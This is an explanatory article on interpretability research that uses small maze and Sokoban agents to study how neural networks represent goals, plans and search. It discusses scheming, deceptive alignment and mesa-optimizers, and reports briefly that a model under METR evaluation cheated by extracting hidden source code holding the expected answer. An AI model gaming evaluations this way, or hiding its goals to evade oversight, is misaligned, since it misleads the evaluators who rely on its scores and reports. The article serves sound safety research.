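# Small models as testbeds for how neural networks represent long-term goals

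## Why study long-term goals in small networks first?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. To study goals, some researchers train a small network on a task that needs many steps of foresight, such as a puzzle that one careless early move can make unsolvable. They then search the network's internal numbers for whatever steers it toward one outcome rather than another. They call such a network a toy model, or a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. It is small enough to study in full, and its task is simple but still requires the foresight that interests them.

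Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, stated the reasoning most directly in a January 2025 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast. He proposed starting with toy models that display "long-term wants" and studying how each network represents the want and turns it into action. If that succeeded, researchers would ask the same questions about somewhat larger models and then, quickly, about frontier large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents), to find out whether they "have a want machinery somewhere" and act on it. Here "want" means whatever inside the network makes it favour one outcome over another, without implying that the network has feelings.

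In an earlier talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso described the work as more of a loop. He would build toy models with a known reward embedded in them, test whether his tools could find it, apply the tools to more realistic models, and use what he learned to build better toy models. He found it very easy to see how his earliest toy models planned, and concluded that they were unrealistic.

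### The worry about hidden goals

Garriga-Alonso hopes to catch scheming, by which he means that an AI system has internalised a goal and takes actions towards it that its developers or users would reject if they knew of them or the reason for them. He concentrates on long-term goals because more money, computing power or access would usually help a system achieve them, whatever they are. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals share the same intermediate steps, including seizing resources. He sees much less reason to fear losing control of a system that has no long-term goal that extra resources would serve, so he wants to detect whether a system has such goals.

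In the talk he called this the most likely source of existential risk without human intervention, but said it makes up "by no means all or even most" of the total. He also granted that people had long discussed the worry with very little empirical work behind it. He wanted to find out, among other things, whether ordinary training gives models long-term goals at all.

A system's behaviour may not reveal its goals. A system that hides its intentions will behave well for as long as good behaviour serves them. Even without deceit, two different goals can produce identical behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

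Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and Garriga-Alonso used one of them when he described his own project as "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the network. They call it the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. If the network that training produces also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the criterion in its search is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores during training, and no programmer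 writes it down.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do this, because its designer already did.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects. They call the second outcome pseudo-alignment. In a more troubling variant, deceptive alignment, the mesa-optimizer models the base objective well enough to pursue it, but only as a means to some other end.

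The maze in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is a thought experiment. The paper describes the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood, and it leaves open whether internal search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Researchers can look for answers in small networks.

Agents that work alone for long stretches make the question more pressing in 2026. In May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in its running tally, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons beyond 16 hours, and in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities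 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is the one with the doors. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A bare score does not separate a model that solved the problem from one that found the answer. (Nor does the cheating by itself reveal a long-term goal. A habit of exploiting whatever raises the score would look the same.)

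### An agent on a small grid

The tools for examining a neural network's internals are easiest to learn on a tiny example. One such example is a five-by-five grid with a few walls, an agent on one square and a red door on another. A neural network moves the agent one square at a time, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the door.

The network receives the grid as sheets of 25 numbers. One sheet has a 1 where the agent stands and 0 elsewhere, and others represent the walls, doors and colours. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The results passed between layers are called activations, and they change with every new grid. A network's size in parameters is the number of weights plus a few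 added constants.

Many game-playing networks are convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small set of weights around every square of the grid. The activations therefore keep the grid's layout. A channel is a set of these activations with one value per square, and researchers can view it as an image. A recurrent network also carries activations from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory.

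The last layer outputs four numbers, which become the probabilities of stepping up, down, left or right. This rule for turning situations into actions is the agent's policy. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. For example, it might get 10 for reaching the door and −0.1 for every step taken, so shorter routes earn more. A six-step route earns 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 in total, and a ten-step detour earns 9.0.

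Often the network also learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. For a situation *s* it is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps, E is the average over whatever chance is involved, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 and the agent takes the shortest route, a square next to the door has the value 9.9, and a square six steps away 9.4. The discount decides how much the distant future counts. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives twenty steps later than another is worth about 12% as much; with γ at 0.99 it is worth about 82%. An agent with a low γ gets little encouragement to learn anything that deserves the name of a long-term goal.

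In model-free training, the network learns from reward alone over many episodes. When a move leads to more reward than the value function predicted, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that move more likely in similar situations. When it leads to less, the procedure makes the move less likely. Nobody gives the network a simulator for predicting the results of its moves or a routine for comparing routes, whereas a conventional chess engine has both by design. If a model-free agent turns out to compare routes before it moves, then training produced that ability without anyone building it in, which is the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

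### Reading information and proving its use

Suppose the trained agent walks reliably to the door. What inside it represents the destination?

The usual first instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one stated piece of information from the activations. The researcher runs the network on thousands of grids and records, for each square, its list of activations *h* (one number from each channel). Each square also gets a label, such as "the door is here". The probe computes

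p = σ(w·h + b)

which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, squeezed by the function σ into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that match the labels best; the test is whether it is right on grids that it has not met. The label can also concern the future, such as "the agent will later leave this square upwards". Success there is more interesting, because no sheet of the input shows the agent's future moves.

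A successful probe still does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose channel A marks doors and channel B marks red squares, and the later layers, which choose the move, read only B. A probe on A will find the door every time, but the information it finds doesn't affect the agent's moves, because the agent is heading for red. On the training grids, where every door is red, a probe on B would also appear to detect doors. Only grids with blue doors would reveal which channel marks doors and which marks red squares.

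Networks often contain unused information like this. Everything a later layer contains about the door came from the input, and the early layers pass along much of the input whether or not later layers use it. A probe can often read the locations of objects even from an untrained network with random weights. Probes for future moves have a related problem. If the agent always picks its most probable move, the starting grid determines its whole route, so a sufficiently complex probe could work out the route from the grid even if the network never planned it. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes like the one above, which can do little more than take a weighted sum of the network's activations, and they compare the scores with those from untrained networks or from the raw input.

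To show that a network uses a representation, a researcher has to intervene, changing activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. The crudest intervention is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a channel to zero. If the agent still walks to the red door when channel A is ablated but wanders when channel B is ablated, this suggests that the network uses channel B to reach the door.

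Even this leaves some doubt, because zeroing a channel can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the wandering may reflect general damage. Setting the channel to its average value instead reduces this problem. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In a stricter test, the experimenter erases the high value that channel B has at the door and writes the same value into an empty corner. If the agent then heads for the corner, general damage is a poor explanation, because very few of the ways a network can fail would send the agent straight to the square the experimenter chose. A gentler variant adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations to push behaviour one way without overwriting anything.

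### The practical case for starting small

Garriga-Alonso's main test case, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than any large language model, and he told AXRP that current techniques might be enough to reverse-engineer it completely. Learning how it plans could then guide hypotheses about larger models. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues released the network and their code with *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), so other groups can repeat the measurements. A person can examine the network's channels one at a time, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports the results of doing so.

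Researchers can also check a probe's predictions directly. If a probe predicts that the agent will leave a square upwards, they can run the agent and see whether it does. On a small enough grid, they can also compute the shortest route with a few lines of ordinary code and compare it with the agent's route. Language models have no such convenient checks, which Garriga-Alonso gave as his reason for not starting with them. It seemed hard to him to probe for their goals, "whatever they are".

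Small networks can also be retrained many times. A researcher who suspects that the agent follows redness can train it again with doors of every colour, and one who suspects that channel B was a fluke can train ten more networks from different random starting weights and look for its counterpart in each. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies could train a frontier model even once.

Garriga-Alonso initially guessed that a planning network holds several candidate plans, scores each by the future it leads to, and carries out the best. On the grid, the activations would contain scores of 9.4, 9.0 and 8.6 for the three routes, and some step would pick the route with the highest score. If this guess were right, researchers could look for the step where the best score determines the action. That step should be recognisable even if the network's representation of the futures and its reasons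 for each score were unreadable. Researchers could catalogue such steps, thousands of them if necessary, and trace the scores back to what produces them. Setting the scores to zero might even prevent the network from pursuing long-term goals.

Filan objected that scoring actions does not make a goal long-term. For example, a system might score every action by whether it involves waving its left arm, then choose the one that scores highest. Garriga-Alonso answered that a network would probably store short-term goals more efficiently, as ready-made skills with no explicit comparison of outcomes. This was an intuition and had no experiment to support it, and by the time of the interview he doubted that scheming would need such elaborate deliberation.

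He was more confident that internal evidence would be hard to fake, arguing that even a very intelligent agent would have difficulty rearranging its own internal structure to fool a good classifier. That is also a conjecture, but researchers can test one version of it directly in a small network by training the agent again with an extra reward whenever the probe gets the answer wrong.

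## What would count as a long-term goal inside a network?

When the agent on the five-by-five grid walks to the red door, we might say that reaching the door is its goal, which could mean several things. The network may contain knowledge of where the door is. It may have a preference for reaching the door, so that the door's position affects the agent's moves but the position of a blue key does not. It may have a plan, which is a sequence of moves represented inside the network before the agent makes them. A goal also has a time span, which is how far off an outcome can be and still affect what the agent does now.

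A network can have knowledge, a preference or a plan without having all three. If the activations record the key's position accurately but the key never affects a move, the network has knowledge without a preference. An agent that always steps towards the nearest red square has a preference without a plan. A network that replays a memorised route has a plan, but it would keep following the route even if someone removed the door. Concerns about loss of control mostly involve preference and time span. Plans matter because distant outcomes are hard to reach without them, and because researchers can use them to predict moves and check those predictions against what the agent does.

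Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. Psychologists tell a goal from a habit with a devaluation test. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. A rat with only a habit keeps running to the old spot, so if the rat soon stops, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and combines it with new knowledge of the maze.

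### How far ahead is "long-term"?

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ makes the time span precise. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The discounted total is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The agent's total is the same as if it counted the next 10 (or 100) rewards in full and ignored the rest, so researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

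This limit is soft, because in both cases a reward one horizon further away still keeps more than a third of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 steps for γ = 0.99.

Changing the discount factor γ can reverse which action is best. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path gives a reward of 1 at the second step and the right path gives a reward of 10 at the thirtieth. With γ at 0.9, the left path is worth 0.90 and the right path 0.47, so the agent should go left. With γ at 0.99, they are worth 0.99 and 7.47, so it should go right. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a less obvious fork, in which one branch gives a reward of 50 and then a penalty of 50 one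 step later. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.5 when γ is 0.99. The best policy takes this branch only for middling values of γ, because a very low γ gives the reward little weight and a high γ gives the penalty almost as much weight as the reward.

Experiments also show this effect. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values only reward with one that also values information. On two tasks that require several observations before acting, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because the benefit of further observations lay beyond their horizon. At γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 points higher on the other.

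But γ belongs to the training procedure, and a network trained with γ = 0.99 may still learn nothing but short-range reflexes if those earn enough. Nor does a planner's horizon always match the one that its evaluators use. *POMRL* (2022) studies planners that learn a model of their environment from limited data, and finds that with few samples they can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge them. (The phrase "effective horizon" also has an unrelated use. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) it is a measure of how many samples an algorithm needs to learn a task with no discounting.)

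### Defining goal representations, plans and search

A goal representation is internal information that makes the network favour actions leading to one outcome over another. Some alignment researchers call it internal target information. A thermostat is about the simplest example. Suppose a tiny network takes the room temperature T as input and computes two activations, 20 − T and T − 20, replacing negative values with zero. If the room is too cold, the first activation is larger and the network turns on the radiator. If it is too hot, the second is larger and the network turns on the air conditioning. The target of 20 degrees is stored in the constants that the network adds to its weighted sums.

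Even here, the target might not appear as the number 20. The network could compute 40 − 2T and 2T − 40, then halve both values at the next layer, and behave exactly as before. To find the target, a researcher has to work out the temperature at which the network switches actions. In a maze agent, the target may be spread more widely, across all the weights that turn the positions of the agent and the door into an estimate of how good a situation is.

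A thermostat has a goal representation but no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Any agent that keeps acting produces such a sequence, so most of the work falls to their second definition, of a causally represented plan. Let z be the network's current activations, s a situation the agent may meet later, and *m* a simple model such as a linear probe. The network causally represents its plan if

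1. *m* can predict from z and s, with sufficient accuracy, the action the agent will take in s, and
2. changing z changes the agent's later actions in the way *m* predicts.

The second condition rules out information that the network stores but doesn't use. But because *m* must be simple, the definition would miss a plan that the network relies on if it were encoded in a form too complex for a linear probe to decode.

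They define search more narrowly, as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and choosing the plan with the highest value. A network that keeps improving a single plan is not searching by this definition.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions required an explicit world model, which a model-free agent lacks by definition, so Bush and colleagues ask only that the agent predict consequences by some means. They also accept indirect evidence of evaluation, such as the agent avoiding or improving bad plans, and don't require a separate score for each plan.

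The definitions give different verdicts on four imaginary maze agents:

| What the agent does | Goal representation | Causally represented plan | Search | Planning (three conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the nearest red square | Yes | No | No | No |
| Replays one stored route, whatever happens | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Holds one route and repairs it when it leads into a dead end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
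| Scores several routes and follows the best | Yes | Yes, if a simple probe can read the chosen route | Yes | Yes |

The third agent matters most for interpreting the Sokoban results, because researchers could agree on every measurement of such a network and still disagree about whether it searches.

None of the four columns covers time span. An agent could search through every possible pair of moves but give no weight to anything after the second, or it could store a fifty-step route without representing where the route leads.

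### Looking for the scores

Garriga-Alonso's guess that a planning network scores candidate futures and acts on the best one fits the table's last row. But the last layer of an ordinary agent already produces one number for each move, and the agent usually makes the move with the highest number, whether or not it plans. So a researcher who finds a step that picks the highest number also has to show that the numbers depend on predicted outcomes. For example, the score for a route should fall when someone puts a wall across its far end.

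The size of the scores would mean little by itself. Abel and Ho point out that two utility functions can assign different numbers to the same outcomes and still express the same preferences, if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A network that scores three routes 9.4, 9.0 and 8.6 would choose the same route as one that scores them 94, 90 and 86. A detector looking for "a large expected reward" would first need to be calibrated to each network's scale.

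Garriga-Alonso answered Filan's objection about arm-waving by suggesting that networks store short-term goals as cached, or ready-made, skills. Both men then gave exceptions on AXRP. A dancer learning a new movement may think explicitly about how to move an arm, and Filan said he would think about muscle contractions when lifting weights. This suggests that explicit deliberation may depend as much on how practised a behaviour is as on how distant its goal is. If networks are similar, a long routine that earned reward thousands of times in training could end up cached, and the search for scores would miss it.

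A network can also find a correct route without scoring anything or comparing possible futures. Garriga-Alonso's group trained a recurrent network on simple mazes and found that it used dead-end filling. If a square has walls on three sides, the network marks it as a wall, and repeats this until only the path from agent to goal remains.

Garriga-Alonso had come to doubt that scheming needs elaborate deliberation, because the reasoning could be very short: the system has a goal, it won't achieve it if it looks misaligned, so it does whatever looks aligned at the moment. Filan thought this might describe a system that acts aligned during training, but that evading human safeguards after deployment could take a lot of planning. Garriga-Alonso agreed, and concluded that his picture of what planning looks like was probably wrong but that planning was still worth studying.

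### Two agents that make the same moves

Suppose the agent starts in the bottom-left corner of the five-by-five grid, and the door is three columns to the right and three rows up. Walls fill the bottom three squares of the second column. The only six-step route is up three times and then right three times.

The searcher lists the possible routes, predicts where each ends and scores it. It picks the six-step route, which scores 9.4, over an eight-step route through the top row, which scores 9.2.

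The reflex agent has two rules. It steps up if the door is higher up and the square above is free. Otherwise, it steps right if the door is further right and the square to the right is free. It makes the same six moves, so nobody watching could tell the two agents apart.

In the devaluation test, the door moves down to the bottom row, three columns to the right of the start. An agent with a fixed habit of going up three and right three ends on the door's old square. The reflex agent doesn't move, because the door is no longer higher up and a wall blocks the way right. The searcher takes a nine-step route up, across and down again, which scores 9.1, although its first three moves take it further from the door.

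This test distinguishes the searcher from an agent with these particular reflexes, but not from every possible reflex agent. With two more rules (go up when a wall blocks the way right, and go down when the door is directly below), the reflex agent makes the same nine moves as the searcher. If a researcher tried more mazes, a longer list of rules could cover those too. A list that covers thousands of unfamiliar mazes is implausible, especially in a small network, but behaviour alone never quite rules it out.

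A more direct test is to intervene in the original maze before the agent takes its first step. In the searcher, the researcher raises the score of the eight-step route from 9.2 to 9.5 and holds it there. The agent should now go up four times, right three times and down once, which changes its fourth move. The reflex agent has no score to raise, because it works out each move only when it arrives at the square. An agent that stores one route without comparing alternatives would also lack the score, but the researcher could rewrite its stored fourth move. The three mechanisms therefore respond to different edits even where they produce the same behaviour.

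### Shard theory

Both the searcher and the reflex agent head for a single target. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, trained networks instead contain many "shards". *Shard Theory*, a summary of the research programme, describes these as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". If a shard leads to reward, training strengthens it, and it becomes more likely to activate in similar situations.

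Pope and Turner first applied the idea to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time the person acquires a friendship shard that influences decisions when friends are around. Filan's introduction to his AXRP interview with Pope (2023) contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

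On the grid, such an agent might have one drive towards red things and another towards the top-right corner, because doors were often there during training. This agent would have no single goal. Which drive prevailed would depend on the maze, and ablating one would leave the other working.

Garriga-Alonso considers shard theory "more right than wrong", and expects real networks to contain extra tendencies, such as going right. But he expects training on Sokoban to select more strongly for planning towards the single goal of solving the level, because Sokoban has far more states than a maze and mistakes can be permanent. In a maze with one agent, the state is just the agent's position, so a network with an activation for every square can represent every possible state at once. A wrong turn is also easy to correct.

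An example from Abel and Ho suggests one way to test for a mixture of drives. A rat should collect a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning a route, it collects all three. A network that adds together its drives' influences on action should make the rat's averaging mistake. However, the definition of a shard is broad enough to include a planner that only certain situations activate, so evidence of planning in one setting would not refute shard theory. A single target that keeps its influence across very different contexts would be stronger evidence against it.

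### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) aims to measure goal-directedness without examining a system's internals. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much attributing a goal helps with that prediction.

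For a single decision, they model an agent with utility function U as choosing action *d* in situation *s* with probability

π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β·U(d,s))

where U(d,s) is the expected utility of the action and β sets how reliably the agent pursues it. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random; as β grows, it almost always takes the best action. MEG is

max over β of E[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/N)]

where N is the number of available actions and the average runs over what the agent actually does. It is the improvement over random guessing that comes from assuming the goal.

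In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best fit is β = log 2, at which the model also gives an 80% probability of walking towards the cheese. The average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from reliably avoiding it.

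One of their theorems shows that if today's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, an agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Researchers therefore don't have to wait until next week for evidence of goal-directedness. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the agent has a longer-term goal, because an agent indifferent to everything after tomorrow would also score high.

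One experiment on a 4-by-10 grid enlarged the goal area and measured the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of the best agent for each version. MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well by chance. MEG stayed high when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, even though the reward covered the whole goal area.

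MEG can't solve the problem of the red doors either. On the training grids, each outcome has the same utility under "reach a door" as under "reach something red", so both goals get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure applies only to the situations in which the agent is observed, and that it depends on which variables the researcher considers. For example, any deterministic agent is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network could overcome both problems, though in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more tractable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable.

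Studying a network's internals still requires assumptions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures depend on how the researcher formalises goals and agents, and that probes depend on how the researcher interprets internal states. It criticises a study that trained classifiers to tell networks trained with sparse rewards from those trained with dense ones, and treated the sparse-reward networks as goal-directed. Such a classifier may detect a difference in training without detecting a goal. This objection is weaker against interventions like the edited route score, because the researcher predicts a specific change in behaviour and can be wrong.

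### What general competence implies about the inside

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently general competence requires a world model. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to another.

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, acts deterministically and receives its goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

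|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a move on a slippery square succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent can meet the goal by starting with action *a* and then having the move succeed at most *k* times in a hundred attempts, or by starting with action *b* and having it succeed more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so its first action shows which outcome it treats as more probable. As the researcher raises *k*, the agent switches from *b* to *a* at around 80, which reveals the probability of 0.8. If δ is 0.2, the bound on the error is 0.2 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.06 for depth 101.

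Longer goals thus require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that this requirement does not apply to agents that only have to achieve immediate outcomes, whose choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as goal depth increased, at about the predicted rate.

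*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, and shows that the result holds even if the agent is competent at a much smaller set of goals. The theorem still requires every state to be reachable from every other. Sokoban doesn't meet this condition, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The Sokoban network also receives no goal as input, because it has only ever had one task. We therefore can't tell directly from either theorem whether the network contains a world model.

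Even where the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues say it proves only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. The goals also come from the researcher. An agent that competently follows whatever instruction it is given must have learned how its world works, but the proof would be the same whether or not the agent had a goal of its own when nobody was instructing it.

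## Which small agents are used, and do they behave as if they plan?

The five-by-five grid is good for explaining the tools, but an agent on it hardly needs foresight. It can undo a wrong turn by stepping back, the door is never many moves away, and it has only 25 squares to stand on. In a testbed for long-term goals, some mistakes should be permanent, so that an agent that looks only one step ahead gets stuck. Most of the reward should arrive late. There should also be far more possible situations than the network has activations, because otherwise the network could use a separate activation for each situation.

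### Planted and learned objectives

A researcher can give an agent an objective by building it into the network, as Garriga-Alonso did in his earliest toy models. The researcher then knows what the objective is and can check a probe against it. If the probe indicates that the network favours red squares, but the researcher built in a preference for doors, the probe is wrong. Testing the probe on a hundred such networks would show how often it is wrong. But the researcher has also decided how the network stores its objective, and a probe that works on that arrangement may fail on one that develops in training.

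The alternative is to train an agent on reward alone. This is closer to how a worrying goal would arise in practice, but the researcher then knows only the reward, not the goal the network learned. The network may have come to favour something other than the reward, as with the red doors, or it may have no plan at all. Garriga-Alonso moved to this approach once his planted models seemed unrealistic to him.

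### A maze network that fills dead ends

The maze network that Garriga-Alonso studied before Sokoban used a design by Arpit Bansal and colleagues. It learned from pictures of mazes with the correct path marked. In the small maze below, # is a wall, A is the agent and D is the door. Each number shows the round in which the algorithm fills that square.

```
# # # # # # #
# A . . # 1 #
# # # . # 2 #
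# 3 4 . . . #
# 2 # # # . #
# 1 # 1 2 D #
# # # # # # #
```

At the start, each square marked 1 has walls on three sides. The route can't pass through such a square, because the only way out is the way in, so the algorithm turns it into a wall. This gives each square marked 2 a third wall, and the algorithm fills those next. The squares marked 3 and 4 follow one at a time. The algorithm never fills the agent's square or the door's. After four rounds no other square has three walls, and only the eight-step route from A to D remains.

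The algorithm works only because the maze has no loops. Suppose we remove the wall between the two 1s in the bottom row. There are now two routes to the door, one of eight steps and one of twelve. No square on either route has walls on three sides, so the algorithm leaves both open and cannot choose between them.

Garriga-Alonso was willing to call this planning, but he thought it was too specific to the problem to teach him much about planning in general, partly because a maze has so few states that they all fit in the network's activations.

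### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. With no inner walls, there are about 38 million ways to place the agent and the boxes. The network that plays these levels carries 19,200 activations from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast on every puzzle as the puzzles grow.

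In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) to test whether an agent could learn to plan without any parts designed for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own DRC, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the circuits in that network.

Two convolutional layers turn a picture of the level, with one pixel per square, into 32 channels. Three ConvLSTM layers follow. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. It stores numbers at every square, and learned gates control how much of this memory to erase, update and pass on. The network runs through these three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. The output of the third layer feeds back into the first.

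Each layer combines the activations at a square with those of its immediate neighbours, so information mostly spreads one square at a time. A shortcut also takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and sends them to every square on the next pass. A final block of 256 units turns the result into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

The copy has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues reported 2.04 million for their network, but they confirmed to Taufeeque's group that some of the published counts were typographical errors and that the two networks are similar in size.

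In the copy's training, the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, and gains 10 for finishing the level. (Guez and colleagues give a step cost of only 0.01.) A 40-step solution that never takes a box off its target earns

4 × 1 + 10 − 40 × 0.1 = 10

before discounting. Both groups used a discount factor of 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long. If the four boxes reach their targets at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, the discounted return is

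2.04 + 3.05 − 2.35 = 2.74

where the terms are the boxes, the final reward and the step costs. The final reward has shrunk from 10 to 3.05, but it is still worth waiting for. An agent that rushes three boxes onto targets at steps 5, 10 and 15, and is then stuck until the 120-step limit, gets −0.95. Guez and colleagues chose 0.97 because it made training more stable, at a small cost in the best performance they saw.

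Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind and 76.6% of "medium" ones. Guez and colleagues had built the medium set from generated levels that a smaller DRC failed ten times, with its memory wiped at every step so that it could carry nothing over from one move to the next.

### What extra thinking time does

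Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and expected three things of a planner: it should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. The DRC did well on the first two. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while the gap for a smaller DRC was 33.5%.

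To test the third, they added thinking steps at the start of a level. In a thinking step, the network processes the same picture again and the experimenter discards the move it chooses. The DRC never encountered thinking steps in training. Up to ten of them raised its success on medium levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the convolutional layout did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but it fell slightly beyond sixteen steps. The 4.7% is a net gain, since the network also fails some levels with thinking time that it solves without it, as Garriga-Alonso explained on AXRP.

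The extra thinking time seems to stop the network from placing boxes too early. On levels that it solves with six thinking steps but not without them, the thinking time makes it place the first three boxes later and the fourth one sooner. Without that time, it gets the first box onto a target about four steps sooner. In one level, the agent without thinking time pushes a box straight towards its target and blocks the way for another. After six thinking steps, it pushes the boxes in an order that leaves room for both. On a different level, the same six steps make the agent take a longer route with needless backtracking.

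The network tends to need more thinking steps on levels whose shortest solution is longer. But the number of steps hardly depends on how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. If the network does search, it probably doesn't search the way A\* does.

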